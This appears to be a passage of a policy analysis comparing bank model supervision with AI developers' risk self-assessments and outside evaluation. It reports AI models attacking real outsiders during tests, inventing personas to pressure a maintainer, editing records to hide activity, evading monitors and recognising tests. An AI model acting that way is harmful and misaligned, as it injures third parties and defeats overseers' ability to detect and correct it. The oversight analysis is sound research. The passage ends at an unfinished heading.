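- A bank can generate thousands of random market scenarios, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, or replay past market movements. The random scenarios raised the estimated risk by at least 10 percent.
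- Regulators want to know the possible loss over ten days. Banks that calculated a one-day loss and scaled it up reported about 13 percent more risk than banks that modelled the ten days directly.
- The rules require at least one year of past data. Using more than the minimum raised estimated risk by about 50 percent.

Banks with low equity were on average 30 percent less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside periods of high volatility, losses did not often exceed the estimate even when banks made looser choices, so in most years a bank could report less risk without being penalized.

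For ordinary loans, there is weaker evidence that banks understate risk more when they have more freedom over method. The advanced version lets banks adjust more of the inputs than the foundation version does. Behn and colleagues found that loans under the advanced version had lower risk weights and higher losses, but the difference was not statistically reliable once they compared the same companies and banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no difference between the two versions.

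### Deliberate understatement and its alternatives

Risk weights can fall without wrongdoing. A bank may have moved into safer assets, the old weights may have been too high, or the bank may have made an honest mistake. Mariathasan and Merrouche tested these explanations against deliberate understatement. They concluded that more than one explanation probably applied, but that only deliberate understatement fitted all their results.

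Their test for a shift into safer assets is the least convincing. When they controlled for the types of loan each bank held, the average effect of approval was no longer statistically significant, though they had only 148 yearly observations with the necessary detail. The effect remained significant among thinly capitalized banks. The German comparison accounts for such a shift much better because it holds the borrower constant. A bank might still have sought approval first for the portfolios where its models understated risk the most. In that case, the understatement should have appeared in old loans as well as new ones, but Behn and colleagues found it mainly in the new ones.

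In Germany, the new estimates did not match what happened next, as they should have if internal models had simply corrected excessive risk weights. Mariathasan and Merrouche also looked at banks that failed or needed rescuing between 2007 and 2010. Before these banks got into trouble, reported risk rose at those without approved models, as it should have. It did not rise at those with approved models, and it fell if they were also thinly capitalized.

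Honest error is harder to rule out. If several banks assess the same company, the one that is too optimistic will offer the best terms and win the loan. Its books will then fill with borrowers it has overrated, even though nobody meant to mislead the supervisor. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened. Their main evidence that it isn't the full explanation is that banks charged higher interest on loans in approved portfolios (8.8 percent on average, against 7.9 percent), even to the same company in the same year. The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than the reported PDs implied. However, the economists estimated these interest rates from companies' accounts and repayment records, and only for a small part of the sample.

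None of these economists could observe what bankers intended. The evidence is strong that estimates got worse when capital depended on them, and somewhat weaker that anyone lowered them on purpose. A capital shortfall makes a bank equally unsafe whether or not it was deliberate, but the right remedy depends on intent. Better data and training could reduce honest error but would do little about a bank that already knows its estimate is too low.

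### Evidence that internal models work

The banking industry disputes that understatement is common. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby group, commissioned *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016) from the consultancy Europe Economics, which gathered data on changes banks had made to their models. If banks were gaming the rules, one would expect more favourable changes at banks that were short of capital or paid a lot to raise it. Europe Economics found no such link. It acknowledged that some banks might still have gamed their models, but considered the finding "wholly inconsistent" with the practice being common.

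The study's funding is a reason for caution, but its design is a bigger problem. Europe Economics looked for changes to models, while the German understatement appeared in the default probabilities of new borrowers, under models that supervisors had already approved. A bank could leave its model unchanged and still enter information that made borrowers look safer than they were. Europe Economics is more convincing when it points out that most of the variation in banks' risk weights reflects real differences in what they own. The Basel Committee put that share at up to three-quarters for credit risk.

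More independent support comes from *The Informational Content of Bank Risk Weights* (Bruno, Corielli and colleagues, 2026), which compared the risk weights of 43 large European banks from 2008 to 2014 with a measure of risk derived from their share prices. The two were unrelated across the whole sample, but at banks with internal models, an increase of about one standard deviation in the share-price measure went with a rise of about four percentage points in risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets. The connection was strongest where banks used advanced models for company loans, about which a bank knows things that a standard table can't capture. It also held in 2008 and 2009 and among thinly capitalized banks, although the sample included very few of these.

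Bruno and colleagues also found that risk-weighted assets were about 42 percent of total assets at banks with internal models and 58 percent at the others. They argue that models can lower reported risk while making it more informative. Suppose three borrowers have true default probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 percent, and a bank reports 0.5, 1 and 2 percent. The bank has ranked the borrowers correctly and could use the ranking to decide whom to lend to and at what price. But under the formula, its capital for three equal loans would be about a fifth too low. The German evidence fits this argument, since the approved models were better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the overall default rate.

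This is the strongest case for internal models, and a good reason for a supervisor to want to see their results. It is a weaker reason to let those results set the capital requirement, which depends on how large the risks are as well as how they rank.

### Whether AI developers face the same pressures

Nobody has studied AI developers the way Behn and colleagues studied German banks, so any lesson for AI here is inferred from banks. Banks were more likely to understate risk when they had thin capital and weak supervision, and the trading evidence suggests that freedom to choose their methods enabled them to do so. AI developers meet these conditions to different degrees.

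AI developers have no capital requirement for catastrophic risk. Their closest equivalent to a bank's thin capital is a model near a capability threshold that would delay its release or require expensive safeguards. Anthropic may be in this position with automated research, and OpenAI was in it with Astra's cyber capabilities. OpenAI slowed the release, so a developer close to a threshold does not always choose the convenient answer. The temptation to choose it will grow if competitors release their own models during the delay.

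Supervision of AI developers is weaker than the German supervision that failed to stop banks from understating risk, since neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get its self-assessment approved. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a well-staffed regulator would be less stretched than one overseeing dozens of banks and hundreds of models.

The condition AI developers most clearly meet is the freedom to choose their own methods. A bank that picked a lenient trading model still had to produce a number that later losses could prove wrong. Anthropic's verbal ratings leave much more to judgment, which can hide the selective omission that Behn and colleagues suspect in German lending. AI tests may also share the bank models' strength and weakness. For example, CoBench can show that Model 2 is better at research problems than Mythos 5, but not whether the risk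 from either is low.

So far, developers mostly get no legal reward for a low rating. When Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings in August 2026, the laws in force did not make its obligations depend on them. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how Anthropic, or any other developer, would assess itself if a higher rating meant a later release. The German banks' estimates were reasonably accurate in the portfolios where nothing depended on them. A regulator that attaches consequences to developers' self-assessments should expect this to make the assessments less reliable.

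## The work of verifying a self-assessment

Supervisors had approved the models used by the German banks whose estimates proved too low, but approval is only one stage in checking a model. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has published figures on how much work the other stages involve.

### Checking a bank's model

A bank that wants to use an internal model applies to its supervisor, which examines the model and the records behind it. The bank must also have a validation unit whose staff test the model independently of the people who built it. Inspectors visit the bank to see how the model works in practice. After the supervisor approves the model, the bank needs new approval for any material change, and the inspectors can return.

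In 2016 the ECB and national supervisors began a large round of return visits to banks. They were concerned that banks' models gave different answers for reasons unrelated to risk, and that the models were too complex for outsiders to tell when this was happening. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. There were too many credit models to examine them all, so the inspectors chose only the most important.

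Although these models already had approval, the inspectors recorded more than 5,800 faults, about 29 per investigation, and rated some 30 percent of them severe. They checked the bank's data in every credit investigation, and many banks needed to improve how they monitored its quality. For loans to households and small firms, inspectors found a severe fault in the estimates of the probability of default in 67 percent of investigations. Where they looked at the share of a loan lost after a default, they found a severe fault 95 percent of the time. Validation units were also often weak.

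Models for lending to larger companies and other banks did no better, with severe faults in 96 percent of investigations. These borrowers rarely default, so banks had few defaults of their own to learn from. Some based their loss estimates on neither actual losses nor representative data.

The ECB let banks keep using their models, but it issued or prepared 253 formal decisions, about three-quarters of which restricted a model. Most of the repairs it ordered had deadlines of a year or more. The restrictions, together with model changes approved during the review, added an estimated €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, 12 percent of the total that the inspected models covered. At an 8 percent requirement, that is €22 billion of capital. The added capital is a better measure of the problem than the number of faults, some of which arose only because national supervisors had interpreted the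 rules differently.

The ECB also noticed that it tended to order banks to change their calculations when the rules prescribed a calculation, but more often asked for better documentation and justification when the rules left the method to the bank. AI developers choose nearly all their own methods, so a reviewer who worked the same way would mostly ask for better explanations.

### The same steps at Anthropic

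No AI developer has to apply for approval of its risk assessment, so reviewers need the developer's invitation. Anthropic has invited METR, a nonprofit, several times. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), took ten weeks and covered the risk of sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It did not inspect the company's records the way the ECB inspects a bank's data. To test the company's answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one before publishing. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind the models.

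METR's questions exposed a mistake by Anthropic. Claude models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of bad intent. This works less well if training has pressured the model to keep such signs out of its reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report.

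Preparing evidence for METR also led Anthropic to find a security incident it had missed. After the company disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked real websites during tests, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across more test runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says these contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, finding nothing else as serious. Inspectors could not read that many transcripts, so they would have to test the scan, which relied on a model from the same family as the ones under investigation.

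Anthropic's closest equivalent to a bank's validation unit is its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which writes an internal review of the company's risk reports and has shared drafts with METR. Anthropic also had Claude review the August 2026 assessment of misalignment. Claude's review may catch errors, but a bank supervisor would be unlikely to consider it independent.

In February 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic risk assessment, this one of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes three weeks of work and more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but objected that the main evidence for limits on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. It added that it was confident partly because the public had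 already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Banks need permission before they use an internal model, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before METR reached its conclusion, so public use became part of the evidence that the model was safe.

METR has not always accepted Anthropic's reasoning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. The ECB can follow such a finding about a bank's model with a binding order and a deadline, but METR could only publish its finding.

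Another nonprofit, SecureBio, reviewed the February report's section on chemical and biological weapons. It received 110 extra pages and more than 70 answers to follow-up questions over two months, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. SecureBio agreed that the risk from known weapons was very low but not negligible. Anthropic has since raised that February rating, because its filters had not been running on contractors' conversations. A review that relies on a company's documents and answers can easily miss the failure of a safeguard that the company believes is working.

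### METR's October 2026 review

On October 20, 2026, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight," and they used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

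They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 15. This was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since the models' abilities are improving quickly.

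Jurkovic and colleagues criticized, among other things, Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. They thought the test behind it was a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's monitoring. The test left out some tactics that models later used in real incidents, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Anthropic had also argued that severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations was unlikely. Some of the incidents fit this description, which made the reviewers doubt the argument for the whole category.

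The internal report included examples of worrying behaviour, and of the monitors' responses, that were missing from the public version. After reading them, the reviewers concluded that the monitoring was weaker, and two possible routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic have people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps, and that it consider how an AI might corrupt the company's own decisions about safety. Bank inspectors go on site because a firm's published account may likewise leave out evidence that would change their conclusions.

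### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Staff may use a model inside the company long before the public can, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the argument, but the example supports it.

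Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six people have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the internal design of the models. The contract separates them from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

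Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks is right about access, since an examiner who is there all year can see how a bank behaves between inspections. But a bank examiner works for an authority that can order changes, while METR's team can only tell the public what it finds, and Anthropic has some control over the evidence the team may include. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

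Gyges, who objected in September that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority, also thinks METR is too close to the company and too small to check it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers a form of payment. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

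The October review is some evidence against this, because METR criticized Anthropic sharply while the company still had a veto. But METR also endorsed the rating, so the review does not show whether METR would be willing to reject one. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their judgment and companies cannot easily get away with choosing a friendly reviewer. This would help with independence, but only if developers let evaluators publish the evidence.

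Good conduct and openness would not give METR legal authority. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Powers of the other reviewers

METR is only one of several bodies that check AI developers or soon will. Few of them have anything like the ECB's powers.

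| Reviewer | Basis for access | What it can do about a poor assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ECB, for banks | Law | Order corrections, raise required capital, revoke permission |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Contract | Publish its analysis, subject to redactions |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary agreements | Advise the developer and the government |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Publish its findings and advise the government |
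| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Demand documents and access to a model; the European Commission can impose fines or order a model off the market |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Developer's voluntary pledge | Whatever their contracts allow |
| Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | State law | Report on the developer |

The EU AI Office comes closest to a bank supervisor, but it has no approval stage, so it has to find problems and act on them after the fact. The Illinois audits will also have the force of law, but a yearly audit is slow for models that change every few months. Under the White House Accord, companies pledged to work with outside "auditors or evaluators," which could mean anything from an evaluation by a team like METR's to a short review of paperwork.

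The UK institute has no legal power over developers, but it runs its own tests and does not have to rely on a company's account. It gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute published a report on August 4, 2026, and Anthropic then did its own investigation.

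The same incident shows that reviewers need supervision too. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice for such tests at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. An evaluator who tests a dangerous model carelessly can cause the harm that the test was supposed to prevent, whereas a bank inspector who misreads a loan file does not endanger anyone outside the bank.

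### How many reviewers there are

Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Putting a six-person team in each of the six companies that agreed to hire auditors under the Accord would take 36 people, about METR's whole staff, and METR would have to give up its other work. Between late August and early November 2026, that work included investigating the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, testifying to the Senate and reviewing two sections of Anthropic's August report. Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot assessment of four developers.

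More detailed assessments take longer to check. Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report relied on three general claims about its models, and the report on Opus 4.6 relied on four. The misalignment section of the August 2026 report has eight, two of which Anthropic divides into four parts each. A reviewer can test more in a detailed report, but only with enough time. METR spent ten weeks on the first of these reports and three on the next, and the October review was light.

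AI developers also replace their models faster than banks do. METR's October review described the risk as of July 15, and Anthropic had released newer models by the time the review appeared. The ECB could give a bank 12 to 18 months to repair a model because the bank would still be using it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about seven months after assessing Opus 4.6, so a developer given as long as the banks could easily have replaced the model before the deadline. Faults in monitoring or record-keeping carry over from one model to the next, so reviewers with little time would do better to concentrate on those.

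Even with only a handful of developers to cover, too few people understand both how models work and how tests of them can go wrong. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that evaluators' methods differ too much for anyone to compare their results easily, according to EconoTimes. The ECB dealt with a similar problem by writing a guide to how it interpreted the rules on internal models. AI evaluators have no common guide, so each new team has to work out its own methods and negotiate its own access.

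Security limits how quickly the number of reviewers can grow. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. An evaluator with an employee's access is a much more valuable target. Anthropic cites the risk of leaks as a reason to keep the embedded team small and to usually withhold its models' internal design, though a larger team could check more.

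Anthropic has turned to the consulting firm Accenture for additional evaluators, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on the field over five years. That money could train many more people than METR employs. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which gives Accenture a financial reason to keep its client happy. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a fund with several contributors, but neither kind of funding exists yet.

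## Testing risk estimates against outcomes

When losses are frequent, a supervisor can check a risk estimate by comparing it with the losses that follow, which doesn't require many expert reviewers. In banking, this is easiest for trading desks, because a desk's model predicts how much the desk could lose the next day, and the bank knows the actual loss by that evening.

### Counting breaches

A bank's daily value-at-risk is the loss it should exceed on only one day in 100. In backtesting, the bank compares each day's value-at-risk with the actual result and counts a breach whenever the loss was larger. A correct model should produce an average of 2.5 breaches over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

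Because bad luck can raise the number of breaches, the Basel Committee's 1996 rules sorted the results into three zones and set a multiplier that rose with that number. A bank's capital requirement was roughly its average ten-day value-at-risk times the multiplier. If that average was $10 million, the bank needed $30 million of capital in the green zone and $40 million in the red zone, where it could also lose permission to use the model.

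| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of this result if the model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1% |

A correct model has a 10.8 percent chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the red zone. The opposite mistake is more likely. A model that understates risk so much that breaches occur on two days in 100 still has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone and only a 3 percent chance of reaching the red zone. A year of daily results can be enough to identify a very bad model, but often not to distinguish a good model from a moderately bad one. These figures assume that breaches on different days are independent,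 whereas in turbulent markets they tend to cluster.

Supervisors have much less data for testing banks' estimates of loan losses. A bank learns once a year how many of its borrowers defaulted, and because borrowers tend to default together, one terrible year does not prove its estimate wrong. Nobody can observe enough years to check the one-in-a-thousand loss in the Basel formula, but supervisors can use a decade of defaults to test some of the inputs that banks estimate.

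### Where banks had too few losses

Some borrowers hardly ever default. If a bank lends to 200 large companies and none defaults in five years, those 1,000 company-years are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any yearly default probability up to about 0.3 percent. The bank's own records therefore can't distinguish a probability of 0.05 percent from 0.25 percent, although the higher one requires about two and a half times as much capital.

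In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to stop banks using their own models for loans to other banks and to the largest companies, because it thought defaults were too rare for reliable estimates. Thomas Hoenig of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told Risk.net that the modelling approach was "usually gamed pretty easily" (*Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs*).

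According to Risk.net's *Banks reject Basel's IRB data shortage claim*, bank lobbyists disagreed that data were too scarce to measure the risk of many large companies and financial institutions, and argued that a standardized calculation would make capital requirements less sensitive to risk. Their case was reasonable for the probability of default, since rating agencies have decades of records on large companies and banks can pool their own. It was weaker for the share of a loan lost after a default, because that can be measured only from actual defaults. The final 2017 rules roughly follow this distinction. Banks may still estimate the probability of default for other banks and for companies with more than €500 million in annual revenue, but they must use the regulator's figure for the loss.

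The Committee went further with operational risk, the risk of losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and similar events. Since 2004 it had let banks use their own models to estimate annual losses so large that only one year in a thousand would be worse. But a single event can outweigh decades of ordinary losses. In January 2008, Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on one trader's unauthorized positions. A bank with five years of records and no large losses would have had no sign that such a loss was possible. Banks supplemented their records with other banks' losses and with scenarios written by their own staff.

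In 2017 the Basel Committee abolished banks' internal models of operational risk because the models were too complex and banks' methods varied so widely that nobody could compare the results. It replaced banks' own extrapolations from their loss records with a fixed formula based on a bank's income and, unless a country opts out, its average losses over ten years.

### The zero-event calculation

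An AI catastrophe is more like the rogue trader than the daily trading loss. Suppose a developer claims that its models have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and its only evidence is that none has happened. If the true chance were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of n quiet years in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The record supports the claim at 95 percent confidence only once that probability has fallen to 5 percent:

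0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

A developer would need about 3,000 comparable years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 0.1 percent. The four years since ChatGPT appeared rule out only a yearly chance above 53 percent at the same level of confidence.

Pooling the record across companies helps a little. If their models failed independently, six developers would together accumulate 3,000 years of experience in 500 years. Counting conversations instead of years does not help. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe per conversation is probably below 3 in a billion. But if users have another billion conversations next year, the record is still compatible with as many as three catastrophes that year.

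The calculation covers only what a track record can prove by itself. A developer can also argue that its models are currently too weak to cause a catastrophe. METR made this argument about Anthropic's models when it agreed with the company's "low" rating.

### Past models as a guide to new ones

The calculation also assumes that the years are alike. Bank supervisors make a similar assumption, which proved wrong when house prices fell in 2007, even though the population of borrowers changes much more slowly than AI developers' models do.

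The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evidence of how much can change from one model to the next. After Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during one of its exercises in July 2026, the institute built a simulation of the problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 100 hacking challenges, each with a defined target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the challenge, such as a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

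For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. For Anthropic's, it rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, then fell to 1 percent or less for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model often ran out of working memory before finishing. Even so, predictions of Mythos 5's behaviour based on its predecessor's would have been badly wrong, as would predictions of Mythos 5.1's based on Mythos 5's.

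The better approach is to test each new model, as UK AISI did with Astra before its release. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), that test revealed the higher attack rate without harming real people. Anthropic's August report argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. But the report also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

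### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave well in a test because it has recognized the test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Banking has no similar problem, since a borrower's decision to repay a loan does not depend on whether a supervisor is checking the bank's model. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison because they detected emissions tests and reduced their pollution accordingly. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, while a language model can learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it.

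Anthropic's newer models had lower attack rates, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute this to better alignment because the newer models more often suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the challenge was really a test of its alignment in its written reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer models did so far more often.

Awareness can also bias a test the other way. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may attack more freely than it would in real use. Astra's 32 percent could therefore be too high, while the 0 percent for Opus 5.5 could be too low. In a bank's backtest, most of the uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks as results accumulate, but repeating the same AI test would not remove either bias.

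Evaluators had raised the problem earlier in the year. METR (2026) said that it disagreed with Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 mainly over the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which the model's awareness of being tested might have reduced. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour. UK AISI did not see two later models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour. In one of its studies, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being in a test, but conceded that this was far from enough to exclude subtler forms of awareness.

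In its August report, Anthropic also acknowledges that, besides the possibility of sudden change, it may have underestimated three things: how common evaluation awareness is, how well its models can evade oversight, and how harmful and hard to detect misalignment can be when it is confined to particular situations. Every one of these errors would make the true risk higher than the rating, so a regulator has reason to add a margin of its own.

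Evaluators can make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated records of AI work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. Checking whether models can tell the difference is useful, but evaluators would have to repeat the check for every new model.

### What one failure shows about an earlier estimate

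The July incident began with an ordinary cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

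The incident occurred between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misalignment "low" as of July 15. Whether the incident counts against that rating depends on which factor in Anthropic's formula one considers: likelihood, harm or safeguards.

One failure can be strong evidence about the likelihood of misaligned behaviour. For example, an analyst might be 95 percent sure that an attack like this would occur in only 1 of 1,000 such exercises, and think there is a 5 percent chance that the true rate is 1 in 10. If the first exercise produces an attack, the analyst should now be only 16 percent sure of the lower rate. A single exercise without an attack would barely change the analyst's view. Anthropic had published no estimate of this rate, so there was none for the incident to refute.

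The incident is weaker evidence about harm and safeguards, because the usual cyber filters were off and the agents had open internet access. The agents were not specifically told to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its rules, although Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The result therefore does not mean that it would misbehave in a fifth of similar exercises. The institute said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

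Researchers can rerun an AI failure, which gives it one advantage over a bank failure as evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then simulated what followed. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

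Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. A developer that relied on these answers would have been falsely reassured. Mythos 5 also tended to interpret evidence in favor of the convenient conclusion. In 90 percent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, for instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers use such files.

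In a similar incident during Anthropic's own testing, one of the company's safeguards, an after-the-fact monitor, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The reruns don't settle whether the risk of catastrophe was "low" in July, but they show that any such rating should have given less weight to a model's stated judgment and its written reasoning.

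### Evidence short of a catastrophe

Near-misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more cases to learn from. The institute concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A regulator can count such cases to learn how often the last safeguard was needed, but would need many more to learn how often that safeguard fails. Many known AI near-misses happened in tests with the usual protections off, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

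The number of incidents found depends on how thoroughly developers search for them. The fourth break-in that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and dated from January 2026, a month before the company rated the misalignment risk "very low". Järviniemi and colleagues point to similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. If regulators held a high count against a developer, the developers that searched their records most carefully would look the most dangerous. A count is more useful when reported with the number of runs searched and how they were searched.

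Forecasts of capability are easier to score. A developer could state in advance the chance that its next model will pass a given test, or that outsiders will defeat a given safeguard within three months. Suppose it gave 20 unrelated events a 10 percent chance each, and six of them happened. If the estimates were right, six or more would happen only about 1 percent of the time, so the regulator would have good reason to distrust the developer's other estimates.

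Anthropic's view that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent on CoBench can be checked against outcomes, because a model may one day reach that score and still be unable to do the job. Bad forecasts of test scores would be a clear warning about a developer's ability to judge catastrophic risks, though good forecasts would not prove that it judges those risks equally well.

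Explicit risk models are meant to connect such evidence to a catastrophe. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. They say the developer should also set out each step from the source of the danger to the harm, estimate how likely and how severe each step is, and account for how the steps depend on one another. Where data are sparse, they would use structured expert judgment and update it with test results and incidents.

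Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt an attack, a monitor to miss it and a human reviewer to approve it. If each has a 10 percent chance and the three are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000, and a developer can estimate it without 3,000 years of outcome data. But a model that can persuade the monitor may also be able to persuade the reviewer. If the second and third chances are each 50 percent once an attack is under way, the combined chance is 1 in 40, or 25 times as high.

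Touzet and colleagues stress these dependencies, but there is too little data on rare failures to measure the dependencies well. Banks' operational risk models had the same weakness and also relied on expert scenarios. A regulator could still require AI developers to produce explicit risk models and use the individual steps in those models to decide what to test. The history of operational risk models is a good reason not to let the final risk estimate reduce a developer's obligations.

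## Comparing risk judgments across developers

When losses are too rare to test a firm's risk estimate, a supervisor can still check whether other firms would reach a similar one from the same facts. Bank supervisors do this by inventing a set of investments, called a hypothetical portfolio, and having every bank run its own model on it. Comparing the figures that banks report for their own investments would not work, because those investments differ from bank to bank.

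### One portfolio, many models

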